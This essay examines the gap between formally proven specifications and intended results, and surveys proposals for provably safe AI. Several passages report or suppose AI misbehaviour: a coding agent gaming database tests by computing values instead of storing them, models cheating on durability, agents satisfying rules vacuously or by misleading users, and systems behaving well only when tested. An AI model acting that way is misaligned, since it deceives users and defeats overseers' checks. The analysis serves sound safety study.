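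A checker can be verified too. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of the mathematical library Mathlib. Its developers have proved parts of it correct and, while doing so, found a bug that could have let a false theorem through. They argue that ordinary testing is poorly suited to such bugs, which are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. But a Lean proof that the checker is correct must also be checked, which is one reason to have several checkers written by different people.

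A second proof checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of their test programs. But they also cite an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program shared a substantial number of errors. Nobody knows yet which result better predicts how often proof checkers share mistakes.

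Developers can test what they can't prove. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the code around the proved parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they reported. Some tests were very simple, such as giving the verifier a program it should reject. When the code and the model are separate, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

Sometimes a small change to the program removes an assumption altogether. The purchase routine overspent because "spent + price" could wrap round. The programmer can replace the test with

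price ≤ 500 − spent

For ordinary whole numbers the two tests are equivalent. With 16-bit numbers, the subtraction 500 − spent can't wrap round, because spent is always between 0 and 500 and so the result is too. With £430 spent, the routine compares £65,200 with £70 and rejects the payment. The budget proof now holds for 16-bit numbers as well, although it still depends on the compiler and the processor to subtract correctly.

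## Why a proven property is not the intended result

Suppose the travel agent has none of the faults described so far. The proof of the budget rule is correct, and the checker, compiler and processor all work. A user in London asks the agent to get them to a 2 pm meeting in Lisbon on Tuesday, with one suitcase, for at most £500. The trip could still turn out in any of the following ways.

| What the agent does | Recorded in "spent" | What the user pays | Result |
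|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | £0 | £0 | The user misses the meeting |
| Buys a flight for Wednesday | £480 | £480 | The user misses the meeting |
| Buys a Tuesday flight that lands at 4 pm | £460 | £460 | The user arrives after the meeting |
| Buys a Tuesday flight that lands at 10 am | £495 | £555, because the airline charges £60 for the suitcase at the airport | The user attends the meeting |

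The formula "always (spent ≤ 500)" is true in every row. The user's actual payments also stay within the limit when the agent buys nothing, picks the wrong day or picks a late flight. The 10 am flight costs £55 more than the user allowed, although the agent's records show spending within the limit. But it is the only flight that gets the user to the meeting, and many users would prefer it to the other three results.

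What the user wanted to come about in the world is the *intended result*. It includes the meeting, which the budget rule doesn't mention.

### Adding clauses to the rule

The obvious remedy is to write down more of what the user wants. Each row below adds one clause to the specification and keeps the earlier ones.

| Clause added | What it excludes | What is still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always, spent ≤ 500 | Any purchase that takes the recorded total over £500 | Buying nothing |
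| Eventually, the agent has bought a ticket to Lisbon | Buying nothing | The Wednesday flight |
| Always, every ticket bought is for Tuesday | The Wednesday flight | The flight that lands at 4 pm |
| Always, every ticket bought has a scheduled arrival by noon | The flight that lands at 4 pm | The £495 flight with the £60 baggage fee |
| Always, spent plus the airline's published fee for one suitcase is at most 500 | The £495 flight | A flight that the airline cancels on Tuesday morning |

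The longer specification also allows a ticket in a name that doesn't match the user's passport. Another clause could exclude that, if somebody thought of it in time. But no clause about purchases can exclude the cancelled flight. The user could ask for a stronger clause, "the user is in Lisbon by 1 pm on Tuesday", but nobody could prove that a booking program meets it.

The added clauses are also harder to prove, because a purchase depends on fares and sellers as well as on the agent's code. The baggage clause protects the user's money only if the airline charges the fee it publishes.

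The specification can also be too strict. Suppose the only flight that meets all five clauses costs £495 with the suitcase, leaves at 3 am and takes nine hours with two changes. A direct flight takes three hours and costs £501 with the suitcase. Most people who set a limit of £500 would pay the extra pound for the direct flight, but the agent has to refuse it.

More clauses can't correct this error, because each clause can only remove runs from the permitted set. Someone has to weaken the budget clause instead, for example to

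always (spent ≤ 500 or the user has approved the total)

The agent can now ask the user to approve the £501 ticket, but above £500 the user's only protection is how carefully they read the request.

### The argument in steps

Let S be the set of traces the agent can produce, P the set of traces that meet the specification, and W the set of traces the user would be happy with.

1. The proof establishes that every trace in S is also in P.
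2. The user wants every trace in S to be in W.
3. If the proof is all that anyone knows about the agent, the user can infer this only if P lies entirely inside W.
4. For the budget rule, P does not lie inside W. The trace in which the agent buys nothing is in P but not in W.
5. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the user will be happy with the trip.

To see why step 3 is true, suppose that P contains a trace *t* that isn't in W. A program that always produces *t* also meets the specification, so someone could prove the same theorem about it. The theorem can therefore be true of an agent that never does what the user wants.

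A well-trained agent might still book a good trip on every run, even though S is usually much smaller than P. But the user would have to learn this from the agent's record or from a proof of some further property.

Step 4 applies to any rule that an idle agent would satisfy, as long as the user wants something done. An idle agent would satisfy most safety rules, including "the agent never pays a deposit" and "the rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting". A safety rule with a deadline can be an exception. For example, "the agent has bought a ticket by its fortieth attempt" rules out idleness, although it still allows the Wednesday flight.

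One objection to step 2 is that W may not exist yet. A user who hasn't decided whether saving £60 is worth six hours in an airport hasn't settled which traces belong in W. This makes the inference harder, because nobody can show that P lies inside W before W is settled.

Another difficulty is that comparing P with W makes sense only if the traces record everything the user cares about, and the trace of the £495 trip does not include the £60 baggage fee.

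### Rules that hold trivially

An agent that buys nothing satisfies the budget rule vacuously, much as a program that always returns an empty list could satisfy GPT-4's specification for finding common elements. An agent that never holds a fare also satisfies the conditional rule "If the agent holds a fare, it later pays for it or releases it", because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.

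A theorem can be vacuous for the same reason. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from FaithformBench, which tests language models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The models received a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. One model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. This impossible condition made the false claim provable. The benchmark's researchers found similar silent changes in all the specially trained translators they tested, and most of all in those best at translating correct statements.

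Assumptions about the environment can make a specification vacuous only some of the time, which is harder to notice. Let "paid" be the amount that has left the user's account. To prove anything about it, the developer has to assume something about airlines, and might write

if always (charge = advertised price), then always (paid ≤ 500)

This is a reasonable rule while airlines charge what they advertise. But if one airline adds a £1 card fee to a ticket, the condition is false for that trace, so the whole formula is true whatever value "paid" takes. The agent could then spend £5,000 and still meet its specification. It could also have spent the £5,000 before the airline added the fee, because "always" refers to the entire trace.

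An agent might also satisfy a rule by making its assumption false. Consider the rule "if the booking site always answers, the agent eventually buys a ticket". If the agent sends requests so fast that the site blocks it, the site no longer always answers, so the agent satisfies the rule without buying anything.

A better specification would require the agent to stay within the limit as long as every charge has matched the advertised price, and to make no further purchases once one differs. The first unexpected fee could still take the user over £500, but the agent couldn't then increase the overspend by buying more.

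Engineers can test for vacuity by using a solver or model checker to search for an example in which the condition holds. For the wrong step above, the tool would search for a natural number x with 3ˣ = 5, and finding none would reveal the problem. For the travel agent, it could search for a run in which no airline adds a fee and the agent buys a ticket. Finding one would show that the specification isn't completely vacuous, but the agent might still buy nothing on the day the user needs to travel.

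### Searching for the best result within a rule

A rule only determines which runs are allowed. Something else has to choose among them, often an agent's search for the cheapest flight or the fastest program.

Suppose 12 flights meet every written clause. Ten of them suit the user and cost between £300 and £480. The other two have drawbacks that nobody thought to exclude. One costs £240 and involves a night on an airport bench, and the other costs £260 and allows only 35 minutes to change planes. An agent that chose at random would pick a bad flight one time in six. An agent that looks for the lowest price will always pick the £240 flight. If the user then adds a clause against overnight waits, it will pick the £260 flight.

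The search leads to bad flights because their drawbacks make them cheap. If the drawbacks were unrelated to price, the cheapest flight would be bad only about one time in six, as with a random choice. Optimising under a rule is therefore most dangerous when meeting an unwritten requirement worsens the measure being optimised. Comfort raises the price of a flight, and in software, checking and storing data take time.

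A more thorough search can make the result worse. If one offer in 100 has a drawback of this kind, and these offers are always cheaper than sound ones, an agent that picks the cheapest of 10 offers will choose a bad one about 10% of the time. With 100 offers, this rises to 63%, and with 300 offers, to 95%.

In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) similarly remarks that coding agents given a target will find a way to reach it, but not always the way the user intended. This is one programmer's impression, not an experimental result.

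Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a key-value database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The values in the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each requested value instead of retrieving it.

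Lorica's account is second-hand and brief, and the program had passed tests, not a proof, but the example shows how an unwritten requirement can be missed. Storing data takes time, and the written requirements did not include storing whatever values users supplied. Stoica and his colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they write down the *requirement gap*. They call the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use the *model gap*. Here the tests used predictable values, while real users might store anything. Writing down the missing requirement would not have been enough, because the program would still have passed a test with predictable values.

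Trying to prove the right property, that a read always returns the last value written under that key, would have exposed this shortcut. If the pattern in the test data gives 49 for key 7 and a user writes 12 under that key, the program that calculates its answers still returns 49, which violates the property. A proof has to cover every value, so nobody could prove that this program has the property.

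But this property allows another shortcut. A database can run faster by keeping all its data in working memory and never writing to disk. Every read still returns the last value written until the computer shuts down. The missing requirement is *durability*, which means that saved data survives a crash. Vagabond Research's *AI Does Not Replace Developers. It Amplifies What They Lack* reports that language models cheated on durability while speeding up a different database. One experimenter played three users with different levels of skill, and the speedups ranged from 4.5 times for the novice to 900 times for the expert. The experimenter read only the benchmark figures and the model's reports on its own work, never the generated code. Benchmark figures can show that a database has become faster, but they reveal a loss of durability only if one of the tests includes a crash.

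### The Warsaw landing

A related problem arises when a system follows a sensible rule but people need it to do something else. This happened on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out when the aircraft's braking devices could operate.

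- *Ground spoilers* are panels on the wings that reduce lift. They extended only if the shock absorbers on both sides of the main landing gear were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots.
- *Thrust reversers* redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft. They deployed only if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed.
- *Wheel brakes*, in their normal mode, worked only once the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough.

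These conditions are meant to establish that the aircraft has landed, since reversers that deploy in flight can cause a crash. The rule for the reversers amounts to

always (if the reversers deploy, both shock absorbers are compressed)

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, and approached 20 knots faster than usual. The annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots do this to have speed in reserve. If the expected loss of airspeed doesn't happen, the extra lift keeps the aircraft floating above the runway. There was also a strong tailwind, and the pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind.

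The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The spoilers and reversers could not operate until the left shock absorber compressed, nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had fully engaged the reverser levers about five seconds before that. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds after the shock absorber compressed. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots, and the investigators estimated that it would have needed roughly another 310 metres to stop.

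The reversers worked according to their rule throughout the landing. The rule used compressed shock absorbers as a stand-in for "the aircraft is on the ground", but for nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground and the condition was not met. Each shock absorber needed a load of only 6,300 kg, a small part of the aircraft's 58 tonnes, but the wings were still carrying much of that weight and the aircraft was leaning to one side.

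The software alone did not cause this accident, though people sometimes cite the accident as if it had. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw gives the cause as the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. They landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, too fast and too far along the runway, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators add that the aircraft's design limited the crew's use of the brakes, and that the manual had too little information about longer landing distances. So the rule contributed to the accident, but the crew could have prevented it by deciding differently, even with the rule in place.

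The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. The investigators recommended that Airbus consider allowing an override in an emergency. That might have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a mistaken crew deploy the reversers in the air. This is the same trade-off as with the £501 ticket, with much higher stakes.

Writing such rules in a formal language can help to identify ambiguities and omissions, as Ladkin finds in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* by rewriting the flight manual's description of the brakes. But even a complete and unambiguous description could have contained the same condition about the shock absorbers. Someone would have had to imagine a landing on one side to find that weakness.

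### From "do no harm" to "never delete a user's file"

Airbus had to replace "on the ground" with a weight in kilograms. The vaguer a requirement is, the more of its meaning it loses when someone makes it exact. Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 story, forbids his fictional robots to injure people or to stand by while people get hurt. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a real program could follow it.

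Weld and Etzioni begin with two systems that carry out their orders but still do harm. A robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. They then replace "harm" with two kinds of constraint.

- *dont-disturb(C)* means that if C is true when the agent starts, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
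- *restore(C)* means that if C is true when the agent starts, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

A direct order can override a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint. The robot on the highway could have a restore constraint that the road is clear. For the disk, Weld and Etzioni write a dont-disturb constraint that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. An agent ordered to free up space therefore can't delete a document that has no copy. It must copy the document first or free up space another way, and if it can do neither, it must refuse the order.

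These definitions make the agent's task manageable, but much of the First Law is lost along the way.

1. The law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni discuss how an agent might prevent people from harming themselves, but they expect that users would find this extremely annoying. They also think that any attempt to formalise it would be "fraught with difficulties" in a complex world where the agent has incomplete information.
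2. "Harm" becomes a list of conditions that somebody has written down. The agent may do any harm that isn't on the list.
3. One of these conditions concerns files and tapes. A tape might be unreadable, but the formula requires only that the file has been written to it.
4. Gordon, responding to Weld and Etzioni six years later, gives "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a property specific enough to test.

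An agent could obey Gordon's rule by emptying every document. Disk use would fall, and no file would be missing. It could also send the documents to a stranger. Yet the rule prevents the agent from deleting temporary files that the user would be glad to lose. Weld and Etzioni's version avoids this last problem because it allows the agent to delete a file after copying it. But it still allows the agent to empty the documents, since each one would still exist as a file.

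Weld and Etzioni point out that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. This is an advantage over ordinary rules, which may be impossible to satisfy together. But these constraints can't conflict because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, since it then never makes a true condition false.

Weld and Etzioni don't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and they list this as an open question. They also assume that the agent starts out knowing everything relevant about the world and that nobody else changes it. Their paper is useful mainly because it shows each step from the wish to avoid harm to the formula. Anyone who saw only a proof of the last step might think the agent had been proved harmless.

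### When a property comes close to the wish

For some tasks, the proven property is almost exactly what people want. Suppose a program has to sort a list of prices, and the specification requires the result to be in ascending order and to contain each price as many times as the original list does. Only one list meets both conditions, so P contains just one output for each input, and it is the output the user wants.

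Even here, the specification leaves the running time and the order of ties open. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one. For 20 different prices, this could mean checking 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take about 77 years at a billion a second. If the program sorts whole offers instead of just prices, two offers at £180 could appear in either order, even if the user had already arranged them by arrival time.

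Lossless compression is another good case, because users want to get back exactly what they put in. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip, the compression library with a proof of this property, to make it faster. They couldn't keep a change until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

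This was also a search for speed under a rule, but it turned out much better than the database case because the rule protected what users care about most. The theorem doesn't require compressed files to be smaller, though, so someone also has to measure their size. Otherwise, the search could end with a fast program that compresses nothing.

Sorting and compression are favourable cases because the intended result involves only data available to the program. The travel agent's user wants to be at a meeting in another country, which also depends on aircraft, weather and passports.

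Defenders of safety rules can also reply that a rule is worth proving even if it doesn't bring success. If the user's account holds £5,000 for rent, the budget proof ensures that the purchase routine can spend at most £500, however bad the model's choices are. For this purpose, it's enough that the user wants to avoid the runs outside P, which is true except in cases like the £501 ticket. P doesn't have to lie inside W. Lorica gives similar examples for payment systems, where money must not vanish during a transfer and a customer must not pay twice.

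This is probably the best reason to prove safety properties, but a proof covers only the harm that the rule describes. The budget rule does nothing to prevent the user from missing the meeting and losing a £50,000 contract. A rule against one disaster can also make another harder to avoid, as the Warsaw landing showed.

A specification can also require more than the absence of disasters. A liveness clause excludes the agent that buys nothing, although proving that the clause holds will depend on assumptions about fares and sellers. A numerical objective can express trade-offs that a strict limit can't. Suppose the agent minimises the price plus a fixed amount for each hour of travel. At £15 an hour, the three-hour direct flight for £501 scores 501 + 45 = 546, and the nine-hour journey for £495 scores 495 + 135 = 630. The agent buys the direct flight, as it would at any value above £1 an hour.

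But someone has to choose the value of an hour, and the new score can leave things out just as the old rule did. A 35-minute connection saves money and time, so it gets an excellent score unless the formula includes the risk of missing the second flight. To include that risk, the agent needs an estimate of how often flights are late, which may be wrong for the particular route or day. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring outcomes this way but chose simpler constraints, partly because an agent that must find the best plan may have to examine every plan.

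Some requirements are hard to express as either formulas or scores. For these, Matsakis suggests that a coding agent save a file listing the information it relied on and why it thought it had met the requirement. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the information is still accurate. If the information changes, the agent has to reconsider, and other agents can review the reasons later. The travel agent could do this for "the journey isn't unreasonably tiring", and would have to reassess the journey if the timetable changed. Matsakis acknowledges, though, that the automatic check can't determine whether the reasons are any good.

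## Whether the safety of general AI systems could rest on proof

Some researchers want to use proof to protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than a booking agent with a £500 limit and could do far more damage. They expect companies to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and they fear that it could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. A record of good behaviour would offer little protection, because a single failure might be irreversible and the system might behave well only while people were testing it.

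### Machines that run only proven programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest proposal. They start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, while a simple program can check a proof cheaply. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program or propose an action, as long as it also supplied a proof that the result met their specification. The proposal has three main building blocks:

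- *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
- *Provably compliant hardware* meets a formal specification of its own. A processor of this kind could refuse to run any program without the required proof.
- A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a physical action against a formal rule before a drone, robot or laboratory machine can carry it out.

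Tegmark and Omohundro apply their proposal to a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and release it from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before doing anything. They compare this requirement to the approval of new medicines, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

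Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems proven to meet a specification will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, but the finished product would be ordinary software, so nobody would have to prove anything about a large neural network. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

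The claim that no AI can prove a falsehood holds only if the proof checker has no bug like the one in Lean's kernel.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. The paper's second example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. The car probably fails less than once per million miles if conditions stay the same, but the evidence is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. Conditions may also change, for instance if human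 drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

A *guaranteed safe* AI system, in their definition, has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. It has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where the details are uncertain, it should allow more than can really happen.
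- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. "Safety" has its everyday meaning here, so the specification may include liveness properties. It should reflect levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally through public deliberation.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. If developers can't get either, they can estimate the limit with a method that becomes more accurate with more computation.

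### A hospital's medicine supply

Suppose a hospital lets a small trained network order one of its medicines every morning. The world model contains three facts:

- The hospital uses at most 10 vials a day.
- Every order arrives by the third morning after the hospital places it.
- The hospital starts with 40 vials in its refrigerator and none on order.

The specification is that the hospital always has enough vials for the day and never more than 60, which is all the refrigerator can hold.

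The proof of this uses the *total supply*, which is the number of vials in the refrigerator plus the number on order. The verifier checks that the network's order always brings the total supply to between 40 and 60. The network needs only two input numbers for this, so the methods for small networks could handle it. The rest of the proof is short.

1. Everything on order on Monday morning has arrived by Thursday morning.
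2. The hospital has used at most 30 vials in the meantime. At least 10 of Monday's 40 are therefore in the refrigerator on Thursday morning, which is enough for the day.
3. The same argument works for every later day, and the first 40 vials cover the days before it applies.
4. The refrigerator never holds more than the total supply, so it never holds more than 60.

The network can always comply, because a day's use lowers the total supply by at most 10 vials and an order of 10 is always enough to bring it back to 40. Within the permitted range, the network can learn whatever ordering pattern is cheapest.

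Now suppose the hospital knows only that the chance of needing more than 10 vials on any day is at most 1 in 10,000. A shortage requires at least one such day. Adding up the daily chances shows that the chance of a shortage in a year is at most 365/10,000, or 3.65%, even if busy days tend to come together. If the hospital can't put a limit on the daily chance, its developers could model how patients arrive, simulate thousands of years, and estimate how often the medicine runs out.

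Each of these guarantees depends on the accuracy of the world model. If an epidemic raises use to 25 vials a day, 40 vials won't last two days. But the model is small enough for a pharmacist to check against the hospital's records, and it's easy to see which events would make it wrong.

### What ARIA's programme has produced

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks what the AI proposes.

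Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and software to check them | A larger version, also meant for verifying ordinary software and hardware |
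| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | AI with guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cybersecurity first, with other fields to follow |
| Wider aim | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Making society more resilient |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part because general-purpose models were improving quickly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected those models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway and would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason for the change in applications. The original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption was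 false.

The results so far are mostly foundations. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, that are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine application teams working towards quantitative guarantees. One team, which studies the supply of medicines, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and modelled the supply chain mathematically. ARIA doesn't report that any team has an AI system running under a proven guarantee, though this may change because the programme continues until the end of 2027.

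ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. There's better evidence for using proof in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American project, HACMS, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. In another call for proposals, ARIA requires teams to state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover, and a separate team then attacks each verified system. Proofs like these could protect a power station from an AI that attacks it, but they don't establish that the AI itself is safe.

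### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of formal rules, so a proof about the physical world has nothing reliable to start from. Omohundro replies that physicists already have equations covering everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have tested models for their own fields, and researchers have begun to write parts of physics and chemistry in Lean.

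This answers a doubt about the fundamental laws, but nobody can use those laws to calculate how an unfamiliar virus will affect a patient. Engineers rely on approximations, which they choose for a particular material or device and check by experiment. That works well for a bridge or a water tank, but much less well for a human body, where scientists often don't know which details they can leave out.

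*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's related worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This risk seems minor compared with the risk from ordinary events such as an epidemic, which could change how many vials a hospital needs within a week. New physics is unlikely to affect that number.

Dickson also points out that predictions require data about initial conditions, which people often don't have. Even with a perfect theory of biology, predicting how a substance would affect a city would require knowing who lived there and what illnesses they had. The usual reply is to prove the result for every initial condition within some range. The hospital's proof, for example, covers any use between 0 and 10 vials a day.

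However, a wider range can make the specification impossible to meet. Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that also covers an epidemic, when it might use anywhere from 0 to 25 vials a day. Monday's supply, including that day's order, would have to last through Thursday, because Tuesday's order might not arrive until Friday. The hospital could use 100 vials in those four days. But if nobody needs the medicine and every order arrives early, all 100 vials would have to be stored at once, and the refrigerator holds only 60. No network or pharmacist could satisfy both requirements, so the hospital has to buy a larger refrigerator, find a faster supplier or accept a weaker guarantee.

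Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser is an extreme case. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material inside people does.

A provable contract could much more easily check that a licensed reviewer had signed a sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that such contracts can verify cryptographic signatures, so a synthesiser could refuse any unsigned sequence. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine follows this rule, but the reviewers would still have to recognise a dangerous sequence.

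### Whether proven systems could compete

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that he believes about a million developers use. He supports formal verification as one of several methods but thinks some papers claim far too much for it. One of his objections is that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. A proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact doesn't help, because it's about a different system from the one that runs.

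Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by leaving networks out of the finished product. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that trained translation programs and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program by hand. They hope AI will eventually convert what a network has learned into code that people can verify. Researchers have done something similar for a simple version of Pong by copying a network into a decision tree, but a translation program is far more complicated.

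Another answer is to keep the unproven network and require a proof for each of its actions. The travel agent's purchase routine is a simple version. The agent can still read offers as well as its model allows. But the proofs constrain only actions for which someone can write a formal rule. If the agent describes an ordinary flight as the last one available and so persuades the user to raise the limit, the routine will accept the higher limit and the purchase.

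Some proposals would use AI only as a tool that produces verified software and never acts by itself. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code. The code queries the tool for a robot's best next action, sends the answer to the robot, and repeats.

Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that compliant hardware would not run those lines without a proof. This works only if nobody can get powerful noncompliant hardware, which is why they call for global standards. ARIA has lost confidence in an international agreement on gatekeepers, which is evidence that such standards would be hard to achieve, at least in time to matter.

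Hatfield-Dodds also objects that adding a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they worked directly on identifying which threats concern them and why. Moving the problem still helps the hospital, because it reduces a question about a trained network to three facts that a pharmacist can check. But nobody knows how to write a world model that covers everything a general AI system might do, and a model with millions of assumptions could be as hard to check as the AI.

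### Defining harm

Even with an accurate world model, someone must still decide which effects to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that an AI must never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Formalising this rule requires defining "harm" and "cause". They acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, although theorists have made proposals. They suggest using several specifications together, or defining harm separately for each application.

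Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This comparison avoids blaming the hospital's network for a shortage it couldn't have prevented. But the result depends on what "nothing" means. If nobody else would order the medicine, the hospital would soon run out, and almost any network would look safe by comparison. If a pharmacist would take over, the network would have to do about as well as the pharmacist.

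A specification can also omit people the system harms. During a national shortage, the hospital's network would keep ordering enough to maintain its 40 vials while another hospital had none. The proof would still be correct, because its specification covers only the first hospital's refrigerator.

The list of people and things a general AI system might harm has no obvious end. Proving that a program resists attack requires a model of that program and of what an attacker can do to it, but proving that its messages never damage any other computer would require a model of all the software those messages might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

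Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are much easier to state than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This property is well worth proving, and proving it doesn't require a definition of harm. But it is narrow, so an AI could still satisfy it by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

### Impossibility arguments

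Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of safety for general AI. They often cite *Rice's theorem*, a 1953 result that extends the argument about the programs Judge and Rebel. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. It states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Omohundro replies that developers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design systems whose safety can be verified and refuse to run any others. The programmer of the three-line purchase routine, for example, wrote it in a form that makes the proof easy. This policy also excludes safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

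Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, by their definitions. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. An *AGI* must have some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

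Consider a system A that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always gives an answer, and always the same one for the same program. Someone writes a program G that works like this:

1. G runs A on G's own code.
2. If A answers that G always stops, G runs for ever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered that G always stops, A would be wrong, so a safe A never gives this answer. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops. A can't give that answer, so it fails to solve a problem that a human can solve and isn't an AGI.

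The proof is correct, but it depends on a very demanding definition of AGI. A system that outperformed every doctor and engineer would not qualify if it failed to solve one artificial puzzle about itself. A second system could solve the puzzle without contradiction, because G runs only A. "Safe" also means only that the system's claims are true, so the theorem has no bearing on whether the hospital's network can meet its specification. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions could still allow systems that are safe, trusted and useful.

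Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses proofs of safety more directly. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers doesn't provide a general method for certifying every finite machine that an AI might turn itself into. This answers a natural reply to Rice's theorem, that a verifier could in principle check every state of a finite computer. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed finite system, although this may take impractically long.

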